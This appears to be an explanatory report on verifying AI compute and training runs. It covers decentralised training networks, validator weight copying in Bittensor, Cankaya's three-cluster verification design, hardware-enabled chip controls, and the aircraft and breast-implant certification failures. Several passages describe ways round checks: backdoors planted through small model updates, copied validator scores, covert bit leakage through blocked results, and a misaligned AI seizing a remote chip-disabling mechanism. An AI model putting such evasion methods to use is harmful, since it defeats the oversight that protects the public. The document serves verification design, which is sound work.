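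When a live run stops, every machine has to wait. One later Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so an hour's halt would have lost about 520 million tokens of training. Psyche limits these losses by removing machines that others report as unresponsive and reassigning their data. Organisers of a live audit would be under pressure to set a low quorum to avoid such halts, whereas a late certificate for a finished run leaves no chips idle.

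### The 40-billion-weight run

Psyche's first large run, Consilience, trained a model with 40 billion weights. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) list the run in *Covenant-72B* at 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan, and note that only approved participants could join. When they tested the published model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, it scored 24.2%. INTELLECT-1, a model with a quarter as many weights and slightly less training text, scored 32.7%.

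The short run therefore doesn't fully explain the poor score. Nous Research had deliberately left out a final stage of training on selected data, a stage that usually improves test results. The two models also used different data and methods. Whatever the cause, a network can reach its quorum at every step and still produce a weak model.

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run to date and announced a move "from provability to performance", with several new models training in parallel. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports training a 36-billion-weight model twice from the same starting model, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche machines. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is good evidence that the network can do production work, but the comparison did not check individual contributions. The two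 runs used different optimisers, so their weights would have differed even if every machine was honest. Nous Research still listed Psyche among its products in August 2026.

### How Templar scores contributors

Bittensor comes closer to paying auditors for their judgement. It is a blockchain network with its own currency, TAO, and many subnets, each of which pays for a different AI service. Within a subnet, "miners" do the work and validators score it. On the Templar subnet, which the company Covenant AI developed, miners contribute updates to a shared language model.

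Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, first ran on a model with 1.2 billion weights. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes that run as the first pretraining of a language model that anyone could join without approval. A validator applies a contributor's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of data. It tests only some contributors this way in each round and keeps a running ranking to reduce the effect of chance. All contributors must also pass quick checks, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

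The validator also checks that contributors did their own work. An honest update should lower the loss more on the contributor's assigned data than on other data, for example by 0.006 compared with 0.003. Choi and colleagues' check on training data relies on the same effect. If the update lowers the loss more on the other data, the contributor probably copied someone else's update or used different data, and the validator gives it a negative score.

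In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported using this system to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported more than 70 contributors. Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B is far behind current frontier models, but the run shows that a network open to strangers can train a large model.

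The scores measure whether an update is useful, but an auditor of a training run would certify something different. A contributor could train properly on its assigned data and add a few examples that plant a backdoor, and the loss on ordinary text might fall just as much. Gauntlet rescales unusually large updates so that no single contributor can dominate a round, but an attacker could make small changes over many rounds.

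The Covenant-72B run also departed from its original plan. Too few contributors took part to reach the target on schedule, so the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress slowed, the team reduced the size of the combined updates. These decisions were sensible, but an OVIG committee would have rejected the run because OVIG fixes every setting in advance. Auditors of a live run would need a rule for approving changes and a record of who made each change and when.

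### Votes weighted by stake

Bittensor weights each validator's scores by its stake, the amount of TAO that it and its backers have committed. Anyone can register under several names, so giving each validator one vote would let a cheat buy a majority cheaply. For each contributor, the consensus is the stake-weighted median, the score with half of the stake on either side.

Suppose five validators score the same contributor:

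| Validator | Stake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.2 |
| B | 20% | 0.6 |
| C | 15% | 0.6 |
| D | 12% | 0.7 |
| E | 8% | 0.6 |

A gave the lowest score and holds 45% of the stake. Adding the stake of the validator with the next-lowest score takes the total past half, so the consensus is that validator's score, 0.6. If A's stake rose to 55%, A alone would determine the consensus, which would fall to 0.2 even though the other four validators all gave much higher scores.

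*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses nearly two years of data from all active subnets and finds that stake strongly predicts earnings, while performance has only a weak effect. The effect of stake is partly by design, since validators earn dividends on it. The weak effect of performance is more worrying, because the network is supposed to reward good work. The paper recommends tying more of the payments to performance. If joint certification weighted votes by money, the richest auditor would have the most power, regardless of how careful it was.

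Power can also be concentrated outside the voting system. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the network, and that TAO fell 15% before partly recovering. According to Unchained, Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's subnets and sold large amounts of TAO to pressure the company. These are one side's allegations in a business dispute. If they are correct, one person could threaten the income of everyone on a subnet at once, and calculations based on the validators' stakes would not reveal that risk.

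### Validators who copied each other

Bittensor pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. This should reward accuracy, but the scores were public, so a validator could skip the evaluation and copy other validators' scores. The practice became known as weight copying because Bittensor calls the scores "weights" (unrelated to a model's weights).

Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copying could be more profitable than honest work even before counting the money saved. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes test a contributor on different samples and arrive at scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.68. A copier waits for these scores and submits their median, 0.60, then does the same for every other contributor. Each honest validator will differ from the consensus on some contributors, but the copier will match it almost every time and earn a higher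 return on its stake. Many large copiers used this strategy.

Copying also makes the consensus slow to change. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and all submit the previous round's median, the median stays the same, whatever the honest validators have found since. A contributor that has started cheating would keep its old score, and the validators would appear to outsiders to agree almost perfectly.

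### Hiding the scores

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the Opentensor organisation, proposed making validators commit to their scores before anyone could see them, as in the sealed votes for proof-of-learning. Validators now submit encrypted scores that unlock automatically after a set delay. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, automatic unlocking stops validators from choosing which scores to reveal.

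A copier now has only old scores. If a contributor's true score falls from 0.60 to 0.20 during the delay, the copier still submits 0.60 and loses money. But if the contributor's performance hasn't changed, the old score is still right and copying pays as well as before. Bittensor acknowledges this limit and advises subnet owners to demand continual improvement from miners, so that scores go out of date quickly. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposes a second remedy, a larger penalty for reacting late to other validators' scores.

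The third version of commit-reveal was released in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. Each subnet's owner decided whether to use it, and Taostats listed it as off by default. There is little evidence of its effect. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a firm that manages TAO investments as saying the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is "now negligible". The firm gives part of the credit to its own product, so even if the claim is true, it does not show how much of the change came from hiding the scores. Bittensor's explanation of commit-reveal contains no before-and-after figures.

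Copying would probably be even easier for auditors of training runs. A contributor's score can change from one round to the next, but most developers will presumably pass most audits. An auditor could therefore usually match the verdict by approving every run, without seeing anyone else's vote. Sealed votes would not expose such an auditor, so the organisers would also need something like the planted flags in the proof-of-learning scheme.

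## Verification between rival governments: three computers that must all agree

On Psyche and Bittensor, strangers share the work, so there is little to keep secret from the validators. Rival governments that agreed to limit AI, however, would have to let each other check their data centres, and an auditor might use that access to steal the developer's models. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design in which at least three computers repeat a sample of the developer's work, and nobody outside learns the result unless all of them agree. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, released the design in 2026 as a working draft to attract criticism.

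Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the developer works with its government and every other company in the country to hide violations, while the verifying government works with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data. Cankaya also assumes that both sides have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world.

Neither side can rely on chips the other supplied. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, which left the layout unchanged and made the flaw nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, each side therefore brings its own computers. The only parts both must trust are simple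 physical ones they can inspect, such as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both.

A government that cheats presumably wants the treaty to stay in force while it does so. It has to avoid detection every time, whereas the verifying government only has to catch it once. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of detection > expected gain

The verifying government can therefore check a random sample instead of everything.

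### One check from start to finish

Suppose a treaty lets a data centre run only approved models and bans certain uses, such as fraud. Someone sends a model a question and gets an answer.

Both pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes out of the building. A fibre splitter gives both governments the same hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. The tap does not report the time, because a rigged tap could hide information in the last digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The developer keeps the original traffic and a list of what it claims each part contains.

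Later, the verifying government picks some hashes at random, which happen to include those that cover this question and answer. Its request travels over a one-way optical link into a sealed room inside the developer's data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers, possibly no more than three server racks in total. The developer's side trusts one cluster, the verifying side trusts another, and a third party trusts the neutral one. The clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers.

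The developer gives all three clusters the traffic behind the chosen hashes, the model, and the details they need to repeat the calculation, such as the type of chip. Each cluster hashes the traffic to confirm that it matches the commitment. It then runs the model on the question to see whether it gives the same answer, checks that the model is on the approved list, and looks for signs of banned use.

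If the three clusters reach the same result, the room releases it. The result can be just the hashes the verifying government asked about if nothing is wrong, or it can point to the hashes of suspicious data. The developer's equipment receives the outgoing light signal and resends it at a random moment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifying government's cluster, so the developer cannot secretly change the result.

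The parties do not need to make their own advanced AI chips for this. A small computer that a party trusts can send the question to a fast but untrusted chip without the developer's claimed answer, so the chip cannot pass the check by copying it.

### Why all three must agree

With three clusters, a majority rule would give the neutral party great power:

| Rule | Clusters needed to leak data or certify a falsehood | Clusters needed to block a result |
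|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | All three | Any one |

If two approvals were enough, both governments would have to trust the neutral party. It could secretly help the verifying government, and they could use their two clusters to approve the release of part of the developer's model. Or it could help the developer certify a false record.

If all three clusters must agree, each government only has to trust its own. The developer's cluster blocks any output that contains secrets, and the verifying side's cluster blocks any false certificate. Two clusters would be enough for this. The neutral cluster helps if one government has found a flaw in the other's cluster, and its result is a clue when the other two disagree. But it also adds another cluster that can block a correct result.

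Requiring unanimity works badly for seven auditors who each make occasional mistakes. In the earlier example, it led to a false refusal 30% of the time. It is better suited to computers repeating an exact calculation, since their results should rarely differ unless one has been tampered with.

Requiring all three clusters to agree is less suited to judging whether someone used a model for fraud. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could make this judgement. If all three clusters ran the same agent, they would all miss the same disguised frauds. If they ran different agents, reasonable differences in judgement would keep blocking results. Cankaya wants the clusters to share as little code as possible so that they have different weaknesses, but for questions of judgement this conflicts with the need for identical answers.

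A simpler alternative is a single cluster that both sides trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit proposed that the two sides run the checks on a neutral cluster they both choose. In one way of securing such a cluster, described by Baker and colleagues, the verifying side would supply and guard the computers, while the developer's side would control the surrounding room, supervise the operators and limit what information leaves. There would be no disagreements between clusters to investigate, but the developer would depend on physical barriers to contain a rival's computer with access to the developer's secrets.

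### When the clusters disagree

A check can fail in three ways. If the developer cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic's hash does not match the commitment, the developer fails the check. If the clusters repeat the calculation and their answer differs from the recorded one, the developer may have lied or something may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with each other, the room releases nothing. The last two cases lead to an investigation.

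Even a blocked result can reveal a secret. The verifying side's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer whenever some fact about the developer's model is true. The result would then be blocked, and the verifying government would learn from its absence that the fact is true, which is one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a limit for faults and to treat any excess as suspicious.

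If the budget allows 10 faults in every 1,000 checks, a dishonest cluster could send about 78 bits by choosing which 10 checks to spoil. That is far too little to steal a model, but Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter.

A budget of zero would be unrealistic because Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If each cluster malfunctioned once in a million checks, the three would disagree about three times in every million.

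Malfunctions are also hard to distinguish from cheating. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. A government that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction risks less by cheating, but the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

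Repeating the check would resolve some cases, because a cosmic ray is unlikely to flip the same bit twice. But a falsified record or a software bug would fail the check again, and each repeat would give a dishonest cluster another chance to send a bit. If the clusters disagree about a calculation, they could use Verde's method to find the first operation on which they differ, and either government could recompute it. This would show which cluster was faulty, but not whether the fault was deliberate. It might also reveal some of the model's numbers.

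Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more information, that ends in a finding of either technical error or bad faith. Cankaya does not specify the steps and asks experts in other kinds of arms control to suggest some.

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The verifying side could ask for clarification, run a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in one area, ask the developer to pause some of its computers, or impose a partial penalty. They also consider who is to blame when a customer breaks the rules on a cloud company's chips. If cloud companies and governments had a duty to report violations, failing to report one they should have noticed would suggest they were involved.

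### Training needs wider monitoring

Answering questions is the easier kind of work to monitor. A few hundred chips can do it as a self-contained group, so the tap only has to cover the cables that connect the group to the outside, which carry the questions and answers as readable text.

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients. Verifiers could treat the entire cluster as a single group and monitor only its outside connections, or they could tap the cables between the chips and the cables that carry checkpoints to storage. Those cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at the necessary speeds.

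Repeating the work also takes longer. Suppose each training step takes 10,000 chips ten seconds, and each cluster in the sealed room has 100 chips and enough memory for the model. Repeating one step would take about 17 minutes, so the room could check about 86 steps a day. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take five weeks, and they must all pass to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of steps were falsely reported.

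Questions and answers are much smaller units. Cankaya considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the developer's data off the verifying side's computers altogether. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifying side could again be 95% confident that violations affected at most 0.028% of the answers from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs.

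The same taps could help detect secret training in a data centre whose operator claims it only answers questions, because the declared work would not explain all the traffic. Cankaya also describes an optional memory test. The verifying side fills a machine's memory and disks with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine kept a secret model in the same space, it could not hold all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks hours.

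Power cables and radio signals could carry information past the network tap. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second, but nobody has yet designed a cheap version for mass production. Three clusters that analyse traffic from one data centre also can't find another one that the developer has hidden.

### Six kinds of evidence

Hidden data centres are part of the reason Baker and colleagues recommend several kinds of evidence instead of more auditors for the same kind. Each of their six layers could in principle cover false reports, undeclared work in known data centres, and hidden data centres:

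| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Hackers can probably defeat existing versions |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | They give only rough estimates of the work done |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
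| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Some layers combine several methods. For example, one layer uses sensors that can show whether a data centre used more power than its declared work required. Because the sensors cannot find an unknown building, that layer also tracks chips from the factory to detect whether someone has diverted large numbers of them.

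The layers also strengthen each other. A government trying to defeat the security features in its chips might need people to find a flaw, alter a design or open machines, and any of them could reveal it. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that evidence from staff may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

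An alarm from any one of these layers could start an investigation, even if other layers had failed. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of detecting a violation. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 88%. If the three that depend on people always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 76%. Joint failure is a realistic concern because one small group of well-vetted engineers could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

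If any one alarm is enough to prompt action, false alarms add up. If each of the six layers gave a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, an honest developer would set off at least one about 26% of the time. The agreed steps for dealing with ambiguous evidence would therefore be as important here as in Cankaya's design.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that the layers based on people could start relatively soon, but that a determined government could probably evade the technical layers until much more research had been done. Replacing insecure chips would be particularly expensive. Four million NVIDIA H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

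### Permission before a run

Cankaya's checks and most of the six layers find violations after they have begun. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a way for several parties to prevent a large training run. AI chips would start only after every party had signed the proposed work with its own cryptographic key. The signers could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares this to permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

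The signers would need to know enough about a planned run to judge its risks, which could expose trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually reduce that exposure. A developer could still depart from the signed plan, so the chips would also have to check the work as it ran.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could do this, called a flexHEG. It puts an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof case. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work or enforce rules. For example, it could stop a training run above an agreed size unless the model passed a safety test. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

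The guarantee processor might require new software every three months or so and would shut the AI chip down if none arrived. Whoever signs the software therefore controls the rules. The signer could be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments.

### Who can change the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start with a system in which a few major states or blocs must all sign each change to the rules. This makes it hard for one group to use the rules against another. But the state least worried about a risk can then block any rule against it.

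A large majority could make changes instead. If states held ten votes in total and a change needed seven, a state would need four votes to block a change by itself. If it had fewer, the others could vote to slow down its chips or force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

A veto is more dangerous when the rules expire. Suppose a state has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign the next update, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept working. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them.

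If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones on some of its chips. If three blocs shared control and two had to sign, two of them could refuse and demand concessions from the third. When an extension was blocked, a chip could fall back on basic rules that always allowed small computations. This would limit the harm, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

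They also describe a version of Cankaya's unanimity rule inside each device. Two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could trust it as long as the two did not collude. Everyone would still need to trust the case around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several cases, each made by a different bloc.

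A disagreement would be more disruptive here than in the sealed room, where it only delays a report. If each pair of processors disagreed by accident once in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 devices would have about 27 lock-ups a day. Developers would need a quick way to restart locked devices, which a dishonest developer might try to exploit.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locked chips. If one side detects a violation, it can immediately stop observing the limits itself. With locked chips, a state that had found a way around the limits could build a lead while its rivals' chips still enforced them.

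### No prototype

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody had built a prototype of multi-party control over training runs. It rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility categories. Nobody had settled who should be allowed to sign, how to manage the keys, what to do if a signer did not respond, or how long approval would delay a run. It rated FlexHEGs that only verify claims one category higher. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, though they accept that early versions may be less secure.

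The political objections would remain even if the technology worked. Requiring several signatures stops one government or company from starting a dangerous run alone, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that it also lets every signer block useful research. Criminals or a misaligned AI system might take over a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. According to the paper, multi-party control is justified only in extreme circumstances, if at all.

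Countries that import their chips have another reason to object, since the few countries that make advanced chips could gain power over everyone else's computers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip would reduce that power, but a country outside the group would still depend on the governments in it.

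## Aircraft and breast implants: when everyone relies on one certifier

In Cankaya's design, neither government has to accept the other's word. With aircraft and medical devices, by contrast, one body usually certifies a product and other regulators rely on its certificate. Two failures of this arrangement left detailed public records. The Boeing 737 MAX, a new airliner, crashed twice within five months. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for more than seven years while it held valid certificates.

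### How Boeing's staff checked Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. It had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to do this repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes both accidents in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

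The faulty sensor measured the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor of this kind on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. On the Ethiopian flight the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3, so comparing the two would have exposed the fault. The FAA (2021) put this reliance on a single sensor first in its list of safety issues.

US law allows the FAA to delegate its checks to private individuals, who for the 737 MAX were Boeing employees. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five Boeing aircraft families. The FAA let Boeing's staff accept about 40% of the plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules, and delegated more as the project went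 on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too.

The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most authorities practise. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to solve any difficulty inside the company before involving FAA experts.

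### What the FAA missed

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing it extended the software to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update some of the certification documents. Boeing had adapted many of these documents from the previous model's, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the information went to separate groups, and the safety analysis arrived too late to influence the design.

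That analysis depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved by only

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The review team found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times. Boeing's draft pilot manual had described MCAS, but the final version did not, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the software either.

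The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team was judging in hindsight, after two crashes, but it gave a specific reason. MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations weren't written to cover, so the FAA should have required a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

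### Europe's first approval

The 737 MAX had a second certifier, EASA, which approved it in the same month as the FAA after looking closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and several other subjects. But under an agreement between the EU and the United States, EASA concentrated on the new features others had pointed out, and nobody had adequately presented MCAS as new or critical. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced European involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

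So two authorities had approved the aircraft and overlooked the same danger. This was a common-cause error of the kind described earlier for auditors, because what EASA examined depended on what the manufacturer and the first certifier had emphasised.

Having several authorities was more useful after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, EASA followed on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. China and EASA did not need the FAA's agreement to stop flights in their own airspace. If a grounding had required a majority vote of the authorities, they might have had to wait.

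### The second European review

EASA then carried out the independent review it had not done the first time. According to Aviation Today (2021), Ky said the agency had "started from scratch" and reassessed Boeing's original safety analysis and its assumptions about pilots. EASA flew its own tests, ran simulator sessions and audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer.

This work uncovered problems beyond MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could also have moved the stabilizer without a command. Wiring rules should have prevented this, and EASA had looked at how Boeing applied them before first approving the aircraft. When EASA's pilots simulated combinations of failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. A second certifier who only read the documents could not have discovered those differences.

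The review still had some shared dependencies. EASA worked with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. It relied partly on their tests for one type of failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's engineering simulator. In 2019 the joint review team had noticed that Boeing's simulator did not reproduce the force a pilot needs to turn the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabilizer. EASA also flew the real aircraft, which made it less dependent on that simulator.

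The FAA lifted its ban on the 737 Max in November 2020, after 20 months, and Brazil and Canada also cleared the aircraft before Europe did, according to Business Traveler's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021). EASA approved it on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

Engineering News (2021) reports that EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA but set some different operating rules. It allowed pilots to silence the stick shaker, a stall warning that had added to the crews' workload in both accidents. It also banned a type of landing approach that needs exceptionally precise navigation, because Boeing had not properly tested the effect of a sensor failure during one. EASA (2021) also applied this ban to foreign airlines operating in Europe under its authorisation. It recalculated the minimum height for using the autopilot, giving pilots one second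 instead of half a second to recognise a fault. Boeing also agreed to develop a more reliable system for measuring the wing's angle and fit it to existing aircraft later.

These differences are modest for a review that took more than 20 months. But the review probably had more effect than the final requirements show, since EASA helped work out the modifications that the FAA also adopted.

### The breast implants that passed every audit

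Under the EU rules of the time, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state had designated to certify products. The manufacturer could choose which one, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. A quality system is a company's procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products, so a certifier can approve it without testing the products. From 2004 TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants, because the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class.

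The approved design specified a medical gel from the company NuSil. According to *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, and French health inspectors discovered the switch during a two-day inspection in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that nearly a million defective implants were sold. Many of the women who later sued lived in Venezuela and Colombia, where European certification had also given buyers confidence.

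TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. PIP hid its home-made gel before the auditors arrived.

PIP could not so easily hide how little approved gel it was buying. If an implant holds 300 grams, for example, 100,000 implants need 30 tonnes. The Paris appeal court found that from 2002 onwards PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and that it bought none in 2004. An auditor could have noticed this shortfall without opening any implants.

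### What TÜV had to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The lower German courts rejected her claim, partly because they thought regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the law required.

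In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. This gave certifiers an incentive to look at less, since they would then find fewer warning signs that they had to act on.

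French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against it in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018 because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch in gel, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale.

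The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence changed its position in another group of claims. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it ruled that TÜV should have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants. The mismatch would have required surprise visits, which the judges thought would inevitably have exposed the fraud. They upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. The Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable that year, though only from September 2006.

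TÜV objected that its auditors worked by sampling, and that PIP also bought seven other gels from NuSil. To match purchases with production, the auditors would have had to separate out one gel and allow for old stock and cancelled orders, which TÜV considered beyond a routine audit. TÜV described the work fairly, and old stock might explain one year without purchases, but it is a weaker explanation for purchases that had been too small since 2002.

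In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of liability. Besides the gel purchases, it cited repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. Auditors from TÜV's French affiliate had played these problems down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grown closer to the company. The court also partly overturned the Paris decision because the judges had contradicted themselves on a distributor's claim. They had dated TÜV's duty to make surprise visits from 2006, although the missing purchases of 2004 were already a warning.

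### Would a second certifier have helped?

A second notified body that announced its visits and followed the same audit plan would probably have approved PIP too, because it would have seen the same factory with the drums of gel removed. One that arrived unannounced would have had a much better chance of discovering the unapproved gel, since the Paris judges found that PIP took no particular care to hide its orders of it except during audits. The health inspectors' success in 2010 supports this, although they may have had more reason to be suspicious. According to TÜV's appeal, the implants' rupture rate was similar to other brands' until 2007, and the French regulator noticed a rise only at the end of 2009.

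The gel purchases suggest that a second certifier does not always need to collect new evidence. According to the French courts, TÜV's auditors had examined order forms, though the German case proceeded on the basis that TÜV had never inspected business records. A second auditor with the same forms could have found the mismatch by adding up the orders and comparing the total with production. Rereading the same documents can therefore help if the second reader does a different calculation. It helps much less if the documents don't draw attention to the dangerous feature, as happened with MCAS.

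Auditors of AI training could make a similar comparison with chips. A developer with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its declared training run needed only 15 million, the auditors should ask what the chips did for the other 6.6 million. They would need to get the number of chips from someone other than the developer, such as the manufacturer, because the developer could leave some chips out of both the available hours and the declared hours.

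Separate certifiers also need to share what they find. In 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration sent PIP a warning letter about a different kind of implant. The Paris court counted that letter among the signs of trouble, but TÜV said it had never known about it.

### The case for a single certifier

The FAA took almost five years to certify the 737 MAX after Boeing applied. If every country had repeated the whole process, Boeing would have faced much higher costs and perhaps years of delay, and the authorities would have competed for the same few specialists. Accepting another authority's certificate lets each authority concentrate its limited staff on fewer aircraft.

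Aviation's safety record is a strong argument that relying on one certifier can work. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The review team credited certification with a major role. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute, so the record does not establish that one certifier is as good as two. Regulators and manufacturers can also learn from aviation failures that nobody can overlook. If a developer falsified its account of a training run and the auditors missed it, there might be no obvious failure to alert them.

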